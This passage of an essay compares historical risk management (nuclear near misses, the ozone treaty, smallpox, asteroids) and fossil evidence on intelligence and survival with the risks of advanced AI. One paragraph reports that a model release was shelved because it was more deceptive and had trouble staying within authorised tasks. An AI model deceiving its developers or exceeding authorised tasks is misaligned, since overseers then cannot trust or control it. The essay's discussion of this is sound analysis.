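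An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but in the main example, "easy nukes", anyone could make one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physics students would rediscover the method, so governments could not keep it secret for long, and they could not confiscate all the world's glass and batteries. Even if almost everyone wanted to ban such bombs, a few people would use them out of hatred, greed or curiosity.

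According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably detect and stop every individual or small group planning something that almost everyone opposes.
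- Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or as world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks no one can reasonably be confident that it is false. Escaping the condition would take far more surveillance and much stronger global government, both of which could be dangerous.

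In the urn analogy, a good record offers limited comfort. Suppose people have made 1,000 important inventions without drawing a black ball, and that they began by considering every possible share of black balls equally likely. The chance that the next ball is black is then about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 is about 50 per cent. The starting assumption is arbitrary, though, and someone who initially thought black balls were very rare would get a much lower figure.

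### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Six years later, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the American government eventually responded by building one as fast as it could.

*Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) dates the first concrete agreements on nuclear restraint to 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline that June, and in August they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These agreements came 18 years after Hiroshima but less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three, according to *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026).

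Later treaties helped reduce the number of warheads from a peak of about 70,000. Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 in January 2026 and kept more than 2,000 of them on high alert, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired on 5 February 2026.

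No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several have had false alarms. On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported five American missiles on their way. He was supposed to tell his superiors at once, because Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not detect the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later explained that reflected sunlight could fool the satellite.

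*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists this as one of 13 near misses between 1962 and 2002. It concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying procedure. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, and concludes that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that none of the incidents came very close to disaster.

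In 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, took a view similar to Tertrais's. He told President Carter, in a secret memo that Time later described, that the warning system's computers might sometimes give misleading information, but that nobody would do anything irreversible on the basis of ambiguous computer information alone.

Some basic facts about the near misses remain unclear. Carter's national security adviser once woke to a telephone call reporting a Soviet missile attack. Lewis and colleagues date the call to June 1980, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to November 1979. The chance that an incident would have led to war is much harder to establish. If each of the 13 near misses had a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 12 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it was 75 per cent.

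The Petrov case also complicates the idea that human minds are the weak point, because the computer was wrong and a person with a few minutes to think corrected it. But he was under great pressure, and someone else might have trusted the computer. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend giving leaders more time to decide.

### The ozone layer and the climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Countries signed a general convention in 1985 and adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the warning. The protocol took effect in 1989, and governments have since added many more chemicals to its list, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization.)

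Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and together they have eliminated more than 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. WMO (2026) reports that the largest deficit in the Antarctic ozone hole in 2025 was 36.7 million tonnes, 27 per cent below the average for 1990 to 2010. The size of the hole also depends on the weather, so a single year is weak evidence of recovery.

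CFCs stay in the air for decades, so ozone recovery takes much longer than reaching an agreement. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment that expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world but not until 2066 over the Antarctic.

Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists measured more of one banned CFC than the reported figures could explain. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell. This safeguard depends on continued monitoring, but Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

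The response to climate change began on a similar timetable. In a 1979 report, the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, also 13 years later, but it didn't require them to reach a particular level of emissions by a fixed date. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covered nearly every country but let each choose its own target. By 2024, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

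The 1987 Montreal Protocol worked much better than the 1992 UN climate convention. Human moral psychology can't explain the difference, because the agreements came only five years apart. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell replacements, whereas almost every business and household used fossil fuels, and the alternatives were expensive in 1992.

Savulescu and Persson could reply that moral weaknesses matter most when the necessary sacrifice is large. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that people cannot manage powerful technology. It also suggests another remedy, which is to make the sacrifice smaller without requiring people to become more moral. Solar panels, for example, became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s.

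### Smallpox and asteroids

Smallpox and asteroids are natural dangers, so they test whether countries can cooperate rather than whether they can control their inventions.

Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but governments did not resolve to eradicate the disease until 1959. They began an intensive campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the campaign despite the Cold War. Smallpox was unusually suited to eradication because it infected only people, caused a visible rash and had an effective vaccine.

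While the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox, it was also turning the virus into a weapon. This violated a 1972 treaty against biological weapons that it had joined. Other countries could see the results of the eradication work, but the treaty provided for no routine inspections, and the weapons programme stayed secret for years.

Concern about asteroids grew after 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90 per cent of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal a little late. By 2022 it had found only about 40 per cent of nearby asteroids more than 140 metres across.

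On 26 September that year, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the impact cut this by about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

Deflecting an asteroid in this way works only with enough warning. Changing an asteroid's speed by two centimetres per second would shift its position by about 6,300 kilometres in ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth, if it travelled in a straight line. With one year's notice, the change in speed would have to be ten times as large. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about a quarter of a centimetre per second, so a real threat might require a heavier spacecraft, several spacecraft or a longer warning.

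### What the successes had in common

| Danger | From warning to action | Who had to act | Alternative or remedy | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 18 years (1945 to 1963) | A few governments | None that governments accepted as equivalent | Missiles fairly well, stored warheads poorly |
| Ozone loss | 13 years (1974 to 1987) | A few companies, then every country | Other chemicals | Yes, from the air |
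| Smallpox | 18 years (1959 resolution to last natural case in 1977) | Most governments | Vaccine | Yes, from visible cases |
| Climate change | 13 years to a convention, 36 to the Paris Agreement | Nearly everyone | Expensive until recently | Partly |
| Asteroids | 42 years (1980 to DART) | One or two space agencies | Deflection | Yes, with telescopes |

Protecting the ozone layer is the clearest success against a man-made danger. Few companies produced CFCs, substitutes were available, compliance with the treaty could be checked, and there were years to act. Chemical companies had little reason to develop the substitutes until they expected limits on CFCs, so the prospect of regulation helped to lower the cost of complying with it.

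These cases refute the claim that societies always fail to manage dangerous technology, but they can't show how often societies succeed, because people remember famous successes more readily than slow failures. For example, doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

### How AI compares

AI partly meets the condition of having few producers. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer chip factories. But others catch up quickly. With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Open AI models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to one estimate. Thieves could also copy a finished model, which they can't do with plutonium.

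More capable AI also has no obvious substitute, though narrower systems might replace general ones for some purposes, such as reading medical scans. A refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, but a country that gives up better AI may fall behind in science, business and war. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). A government that believes this will be reluctant to accept limits.

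It looks possible to check compliance with an AI agreement, but only partly. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a better algorithm, unlike CFCs, leaves no trace in the atmosphere. In Gan's model, the time to respond to cheating also shrinks during a pause.

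The greatest difference may be the time available. Researchers warned about intelligent machines decades ago, but the first widely noticed call for a pause was an open letter in 2023. If governments took 13 years to act on it, as they did with ozone, they would act in 2036. That would be four years before Erdil's date for full automation, but nine years after the AI Futures Project's date for AI that can replace the best AI researchers. If the AI Futures Project is right, governments would have to act much faster than in any case in the table.

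Companies can act faster than governments. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

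This is evidence that a leading company will give up a release for safety reasons. But OpenAI chose the standard and could have lowered it, and rivals were free to carry on. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision delayed it by weeks rather than years. An agreement to pause would require a much greater sacrifice.

### Slow institutions

Others think society will have more time than these forecasts suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly and eventually transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the abilities of AI models will. An AI might design a drug in days, while clinical trials still take years. In an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that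 where mistakes could endanger people, AI comes into use decades after its invention.

Institutions adopt new technology slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that every new AI ability will change the world at once. But this slowness also delays protection. A hospital that takes five years to approve a new AI system may take just as long to replace old software that AI can now break into. Criminals don't need anyone's approval, so they may adopt AI long before their targets do.

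Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, and don't treat slowness as a sufficient defence. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected protection. They also ask how to make drug trials faster, instead of accepting that they must always take years. If reforms like these work, institutions will adopt both AI and protection against it sooner.

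The disagreement depends on whether a danger requires wide adoption. An AI can't misuse control of a power grid until someone connects it to one, so cautious engineers provide protection there. But AI companies adopt their own models almost immediately. If the danger comes from AI research inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals and power companies will not delay it. Kapoor and colleagues have evidence of a different obstacle. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote, though newer models may do better.

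### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Only a civilisation that has survived can review its record. If 1,000 worlds each ran a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, and another 1,000 each ran a risk of 0.1 per cent, about 443 of the first group and 922 of the second would remain after 81 years. Historians in the surviving worlds of both groups would find no extinction in their own world's past.

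Philosophers disagree about what those historians should infer. One view is that their survival is no evidence of safety, because they could not have observed anything else. John Leslie argued against this view with a story about a firing squad. If fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death. On Leslie's reasoning, the historians' survival does favour the lower risk in this example, but only by about two to one.

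The absence of nuclear war is somewhat better evidence, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 4 per cent a year since 1945, the world would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years, so the true risk was probably lower. But it is hard to tell from the record whether the risk was 1 per cent a year or 0.1 per cent. Over the next century, the higher rate would mean a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war and the lower rate a 10 per cent chance. As Bunn points out, even a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up over the long term.

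AI has a much shorter record. If the risk of catastrophe had been 10 per cent a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, humanity would still have had about a two in three chance of surviving the first four years. Near misses can provide more information than survival alone, because people remain to study them, but only if those involved report them. The full details of Petrov's false alarm became public only many years later.

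## What fossils and living animals show about intelligence and survival

The history of nuclear near misses and environmental treaties spans less than a century, while fossils record survival and extinction over hundreds of millions of years. However, no animal in the fossil record had technology like ours.

### A group of species and a single species

The oldest undoubted dinosaur fossils are a little over 230 million years old. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid about 10 kilometres across hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Dust and soot blocked the sunlight, plants stopped growing, and about three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except some of the birds. Volcanoes in India were also erupting on a huge scale around that time, but most researchers think the impact was the main cause of the extinction.

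By then, non-avian dinosaurs had lasted about 165 million years, some 550 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old. This compares a large group of species with a single species, so it doesn't show that dinosaurs were much better at surviving than people are. Most dinosaur species did not last long. *Stegosaurus* had been extinct for nearly 80 million years when *Tyrannosaurus rex* appeared, and *T. rex* existed for only about the last two million years before the impact. A fair comparison would be between *T. rex* and *Homo sapiens*, or between the non-avian dinosaurs and the mammals, which have lasted roughly 200 million years and still exist.

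In the fossil record, a mammal species typically lasts about a million years. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, such a species has a one in a million chance of dying out in any year, or about 1 in 10,000 per century. About 74 per cent of such species would reach the age of 300,000, so humanity's survival to that age is not unusual. The true risk to humans from natural causes is probably lower, because few wild mammals are as numerous or as widespread. These estimates exclude dangers that people create.

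At that rate, a single species would have less than a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of lasting 165 million years. Dinosaurs lasted because new species kept appearing as old ones died out. By contrast, only one human species is left, though several others were alive 100,000 years ago.

### How researchers judge the intelligence of extinct animals

Brains rarely fossilise, so palaeontologists study endocasts, which are casts or digital models of the space inside the skull. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so researchers often divide an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body weight. The result is the encephalisation quotient, or EQ. *Necdin*, a paper mainly about a protein in nerve cells, gives an EQ above 7 for humans and about 0.25 for mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs.

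*Neuroanatomy of the late Cretaceous Thescelosaurus neglectus* describes a plant-eating dinosaur whose brain size relative to its body was within the range of living reptiles. The part of its inner ear used for hearing was short, which suggests that it lived in small groups and did not communicate much by calls. Both inferences depend on patterns in living animals that might not hold for dinosaurs.

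Brain size is also a poor guide to the number of neurons. A painted turtle, a short-tailed shrew and a small bird called a goldcrest all have brains weighing about 0.37 grams. The turtle's contains 14 million neurons, the shrew's 59 million and the goldcrest's 164 million.

### The dispute over *Tyrannosaurus*

In 2023 Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose team had counted the neurons in human brains, estimated that *T. rex* had 3.3 billion neurons in its telencephalon, about as many as a baboon has. The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, which is important for thinking, perception and movement. She had compared the brain and body sizes of 29 species of dinosaurs and pterosaurs (flying reptiles). Theropods, the mostly meat-eating group that includes *T. rex* and birds, seemed to have brains as large for their bodies as living birds do, so she assumed that their neurons were as densely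 packed. She speculated that large theropods might have made tools and had a culture.

In *How smart was T. rex?* (2024), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues disputed almost every step. The estimate of 3.3 billion neurons assumes a 343-gram brain that filled the whole braincase. Herculano-Houzel had acknowledged that this assumption might make theropod brains too large, according to Sciworthy. Caspar and colleagues saw no sign that the brain of *T. rex* pressed against the bone, as a bird's does. They instead assumed, based on large alligators and crocodiles, that the brain filled 31 to 42 per cent of the space, which gives 118 to 160 grams for the same skull.

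They also thought *T. rex* probably had the neuron density of a reptile. Among living reptiles and birds, species with larger brains for their size tend to have more densely packed neurons, and by the new measurements *T. rex* had a reptile-sized brain for its body. The table shows how much each assumption changes the estimate for this one skull. The first row uses Herculano-Houzel's formulas, and the others use those of Caspar and colleagues.

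| Assumed brain weight | Neurons at bird density | Neurons at reptile density |
|---|---|---|
| 343 g (fills the braincase) | 3.3 billion | 446 million |
| 160 g (fills 42%) | 1.6 billion | 342 million |
| 118 g (fills 31%) | 1.3 billion | 280 million |

Halving the brain's weight roughly halves the estimated number of neurons at bird density, but switching from bird to reptile density divides the estimate by about five to seven. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the choice of neuron density, which nobody can measure in a fossil. VocabFire's *Scientists Argue over Intelligence of T. Rex* (2024) reports that Herculano-Houzel stands by her result and defends using living relatives such as ostriches and chickens.

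In *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated the neuron count with a method that accounts for *T. rex*'s place on the family tree. Assuming reptile-like neuron density, they got about 378 million neurons, close to the lower figures, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 100 million to 1.3 billion. They used the brain measurements of Caspar and colleagues, so their result is not an independent check on the size of the brain. They also found that the choice between bird and reptile densities affected the estimate more than the statistical method did.

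Even a reliable neuron count might not show how *T. rex* behaved. In the part of the brain that corresponds to our cortex, crows and their relatives have 6 to 17 times as many neurons as pigeons, but only a sixth to a half as many as large monkeys and apes. Yet they typically do as well as monkeys and apes in tests, and pigeons match both the crow family and the primates at some tasks involving numbers and short-term memory. Giraffes have about 1.7 billion neurons in the telencephalon, more than capuchin monkeys, which use tools. A giraffe probably needs many of them to control and sense its much larger body.

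Caspar and colleagues also checked the neuron method's predictions about breeding age and lifespan against fossils. Herculano-Houzel's formulas imply that *T. rex* could breed at four or five years old and lived for 42 to 49 years. Bone tissue suggests that it began breeding at about 12 to 15, and the oldest known specimen died at no more than about 33. The formulas also predict that *Apatosaurus* could breed at 2.2 years old, which is absurdly early for a plant-eater of more than 30 tonnes. Herculano-Houzel could answer that the formulas don't apply to *Apatosaurus*, because they come from warm-blooded animals and she thinks it was cold-blooded, but most other evidence suggests it wasn't.

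The critics had argued that some dolphins appear to have far more cortical neurons than humans do, without any sign of greater intelligence. They withdrew this example in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) because a new count in a minke whale suggested that the earlier figures were much too high. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons for humans and 6 to 11 billion for large-brained species such as whales and elephants.

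Caspar and colleagues' 2025 paper was a reply to a third group, Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), who had criticised both sides for oversimplifying in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*. Jensen's group favoured the hypothesis that warm-blooded animals, which need much more food, evolved larger and denser brains to help them find it. Caspar's group answered that some theropods kept small brains for about 150 million years despite being warm-blooded. But the two groups agree that current estimates of dinosaur neuron numbers are too vague to show how intelligent dinosaurs were.

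So the dispute gives little support to the idea that *T. rex* had baboon-like intelligence, but it doesn't establish that *T. rex* was dim. The most useful finding about survival may be that a lineage of large predators could last 150 million years with brains built much like a crocodile's.

### Brains and the end-Cretaceous extinction

Birds were the only dinosaurs to survive the impact, and larger brains may have helped them. In 2021 Christopher Torres, Mark Norell and Julia Clarke described a nearly complete skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed seabird from the Late Cretaceous, the period that ended with the impact. Its brain was shaped more like those of earlier bird-like dinosaurs than those of living birds, which have a relatively larger telencephalon. Torres and colleagues suggested that a larger telencephalon, and the sharper senses that may have come with it, could partly explain why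 the ancestors of living birds survived when other birds did not.

This evidence is limited because few good skulls of Cretaceous birds exist and only a few lineages of birds survived. The survivors may also have shared other advantages. A bird that could live on seeds would still have had food after plants stopped growing, and one that lived on the ground could have survived without forests.

Other animals make brain size a less convincing explanation for survival. Crocodiles and turtles survived with small brains, so a large brain was not necessary. Nor was it sufficient, since the theropods most closely related to birds died out even though Caspar and colleagues found that their brains were about as large for their bodies as those of living birds.

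The mammals that survived had small brains by modern standards. *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) ‘Archaic’ Mammal Onychodectes* describes one from soon after the impact that had a small neocortex, the part of the brain mammals use for learning and reasoning.

*Placental crises* describes a steep rise in the size of the largest mammals after the dinosaurs died out. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues scanned newly discovered skulls for a 2022 study, "Brawn before brains", and found that relative brain size fell during the first ten million years after the extinction because bodies grew faster than brains. Several groups of mammals later evolved larger brains independently, perhaps because competition had increased. Early on, when there were few competitors, mammals seem to have benefited more from larger bodies than from greater intelligence.

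### Larger brains in living mammals

Living mammals with large brains tend to face a higher risk of extinction. Eric Abelson reported in 2016 that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, especially if the animals were small. In the same year, Alejandro González-Voyer and colleagues examined 474 species to find out why. Species with larger brains tended to have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, all of which made them more vulnerable. Apart from these effects, brain size made no difference overall, but among primates it was also directly linked to higher risk.

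Slow reproduction is therefore the main confounder. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that litter size was the only trait clearly linked to brain size in marsupials, and that species with larger brains tended to have smaller litters. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* examined 156 species and found that mammals with small litters were at greater risk, as were those vulnerable to hunting.

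But large brains also have benefits. *Slowly but Surely* found that young primates were more likely to survive in larger-brained species, even though they took longer to grow up. Brain size had about twice as strong an effect as body size. A large brain could therefore help each animal live longer while making it harder for the species to recover from a sudden fall in numbers.

Reproduction also complicates comparisons between dinosaurs and mammals. Large mammals usually have one baby at a time, while even enormous dinosaurs laid clutches of eggs. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* discusses a hypothesis by Christine Janis and Matthew Carrano that this difference made large dinosaurs less vulnerable to extinction than large mammals. If so, dinosaurs may have lasted so long partly because of how they reproduced, which makes their long history weaker evidence about whether they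 needed intelligence.

### Brain size in the last ice age

By contrast, the extinctions of the last ice age suggest that larger brains helped mammals survive. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. On average, the living species had brains 83 per cent larger than extinct species of the same body size.

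The difference fell to 53 per cent when Dembitzer and colleagues allowed for differences between major groups such as primates and carnivores, and to 14 per cent when they used the full family tree. Most of the raw difference therefore comes from comparing different kinds of mammals. Giant ground sloths, for example, had small brains and died out, while elephants have large brains and survived. But many of the small-brained giants lived in South America or Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. Some might have died out for that reason even if they had been cleverer.

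The remaining 14 per cent is still statistically significant. But body size mattered much more. A model using only body size and the family tree explained 81 per cent of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this to 84 per cent. Dembitzer and colleagues argue that larger brains helped animals cope with hunters and a changing climate, and that this outweighed the disadvantage of breeding slowly. They did not include breeding rates in their models, so they could not measure the effect of slow breeding directly.

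Both findings could be right, since the dangers have changed. A flexible animal might learn to avoid people with spears but have no way to avoid the loss of its forest. *Threat Diversity Will Erode Mammalian Phylogenetic Diversity in the Near Future* reports that primates threatened by hunting tend to be large, while those threatened by logging tend to be inflexible in how they live. Living species also survived the ice age, so studies of them leave out the animals that did worst.

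### What happened when people arrived

The same extinctions are the clearest case of one species using its abilities to destroy others. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues estimated in 2004 that Australia had lost about 88 per cent of its large-mammal genera (groups of closely related species), South America 83 per cent, North America 72 per cent, northern Eurasia 36 per cent and Africa 18 per cent. Losses were greatest on the continents that people reached last.

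The timing also suggests that people were responsible. Most of Australia's giant animals had gone by about 40,000 years ago, and most of those in the Americas disappeared nearly 30,000 years later, both times after people arrived. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum post by kpurens, points out that American animals had survived many similar climate changes without major losses. The evidence is even clearer in New Zealand, where people settled around 1300 and the moa, giant flightless birds, were gone within about two centuries, without any great change in climate.

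The case for climate change as a cause of extinction is stronger elsewhere. In the Americas, people spread while the ice sheets were melting and habitats were shifting, so the effects of people and climate are hard to separate. Mammoths on St Paul Island, off Alaska, died out about 5,600 years ago with no people present, apparently because their fresh water ran out. Many researchers think climate change reduced some populations and hunters then killed the remaining animals. On that view, people were still a cause, because most of the same species had survived earlier warm periods, when no people were present.

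Hunters could have wiped out a species without killing many animals each year or intending to wipe it out. If a herd can grow by at most 2 per cent a year and hunters kill 3 per cent, it shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. Hunters would notice little change from one year to the next, but the herd would halve in 69 years and lose 99 per cent of its members in about 460.

A common explanation for Africa's milder losses, which kpurens also gives, is that African animals evolved alongside human ancestors whose hunting improved over hundreds of thousands of years, so they had time to become wary. Animals elsewhere suddenly met skilled hunters they had not evolved to fear. This is plausible but hard to prove. Africa's most vulnerable species may instead have disappeared before the ice-age count began, since several large ones died out over the previous few million years. In either case, hunters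 in Africa were as intelligent as those in Australia, so the difference must lie in the animals or their surroundings.

Intelligence did not keep our closest relatives, the Neanderthals, from dying out. Their brains were as large as ours, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread into Europe. They lived in small, scattered groups, which may have contributed more to their extinction than any difference in intelligence. Some had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

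### Does high intelligence favour survival?

The biologist Ernst Mayr doubted that evolution favours high intelligence. In a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan about whether other civilisations exist, he argued that useful features tend to evolve repeatedly. Eyes have evolved independently at least 40 times, but intelligence capable of building a civilisation has appeared only once. Mayr thought this was either because natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence or because such intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to evolve. He noted that millions of species get along well without it. Sagan replied that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid, and he saw a general trend towards greater intelligence in the fossil record.

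The linguist Noam Chomsky has often cited Mayr to support the suggestion that intelligence may be a "lethal mutation". He adds that the average species lasts about 100,000 years, so humans would already be overdue for extinction. The usual figure for mammals is about ten times as long. If Chomsky's figure were right, only 5 per cent of species would last as long as *Homo sapiens* already has.

Mayr's argument is also weak evidence that intelligence is lethal, because a trait that rarely evolves can still last a long time. Feathers seem to have evolved only once, yet feathered animals have existed for more than 150 million years. If high intelligence is useful but hard to evolve, it would be rare however long intelligent species survive. The first intelligent species might also prevent others from evolving by taking over their habitats.

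Mayr has a stronger case when he denies that technological intelligence was bound to appear. Caspar and colleagues count only 9 genera of birds and 20 of primates that use tools in a strict sense. Among crows, only two species are known to make and use tools in the wild. Both live on remote islands and have unusually straight beaks. Their mainland relatives are also clever but seem to have had less need for tools, since an animal with a suitable beak or claw can usually manage without them.

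In 1982 the palaeontologist Dale Russell designed a "dinosauroid", an upright, human-like animal that the small, large-brained theropod now called *Stenonychosaurus* might have become if the asteroid had not struck. Measurements by Caspar and colleagues put the brain of *Stenonychosaurus* at 39 grams and its body at 47 kilograms. If its neurons were as dense as a bird's, it had about 575 million in its telencephalon, within the range of living crows. Crows have not built a civilisation, although birds have had 66 million years since the asteroid.

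In a Forbes article quoted by rfmcdonald, the neuroscientist Lori Marino calls the idea of human-like dinosaurs absurd. She says no data suggest that complex technology helps a species survive over evolutionary timescales. That is true, but no data suggest that it makes survival less likely either. Unlike dinosaurs, a technological species could deflect an asteroid or build a nuclear weapon. One such species, only 300,000 years old, is too little evidence to tell which ability will matter more.

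## Testing the comparison between AI and a species

AI is not a species, so we can draw conclusions about it from the fate of dinosaurs or gorillas only by analogy. In an argument by analogy, we know that two cases are alike in some ways and that one has a further feature, and we conclude that the other has it too. Philosophers have tried to work out when this is reasonable.

### When an analogy works

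Counting similarities isn't enough to test a comparison, because some similarities weaken its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But the warmer climate was probably better for life, because freezing makes it harder for anything to live. The extra similarity therefore counts against life on Mars today.

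Some similarities are irrelevant to whether two things are alike in other ways. Swans of the same colour are like lines of the same length in one respect, since in both cases two things that match a third also match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think that lines of the same length do.

AI doesn't have to look like an animal for the comparison to work. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines an analogy by relations that hold in both cases, even if the things themselves look nothing alike.

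The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The two cases must share observable features, and in the familiar case those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred in the other. The cases must also have no known essential differences. Physicists once compared heat to a flowing fluid, but by Hesse's standard the comparison failed when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

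These conditions are sometimes too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, and he guessed correctly that it would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause connecting this property to the other twelve. Paul Bartha therefore later allowed other kinds of connection, such as a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He requires a clear connection in the familiar case and good reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new one.

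For comparisons between AI and animals, these conditions give a short test:

1. State exactly what the comparison is supposed to show about AI.
2. Find out what caused the outcome in the animal case.
3. Check whether the same cause is present, or likely, in the case of AI.
4. Look for the most damaging difference (the worst disanalogy), and weaken the conclusion until it survives.

A pharmacologist's guess from 1934 would pass a similar test. He noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S shape, an effect previously known only from morphine. Its chemical structure also resembled morphine's, and structure largely determines what a drug does, so he guessed that it would relieve pain. The analogy gave him a good reason to test the compound, but he still needed the trials in animals and then people that showed he was right.

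### Dinosaurs and the asteroid

Economist Daron Acemoglu's newspaper column *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk* (2021) opens with the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs' dominance. Dominance didn't cause their extinction, and most of the species that died with them had never been dominant, which weakens the usual lesson that dominance doesn't last and that humans could therefore lose theirs to AI. Dinosaurs also couldn't see the asteroid coming and had no institutions that could respond. Their extinction does show that long dominance doesn't guarantee safety, which counters the argument that humans will stay in charge because they always have.

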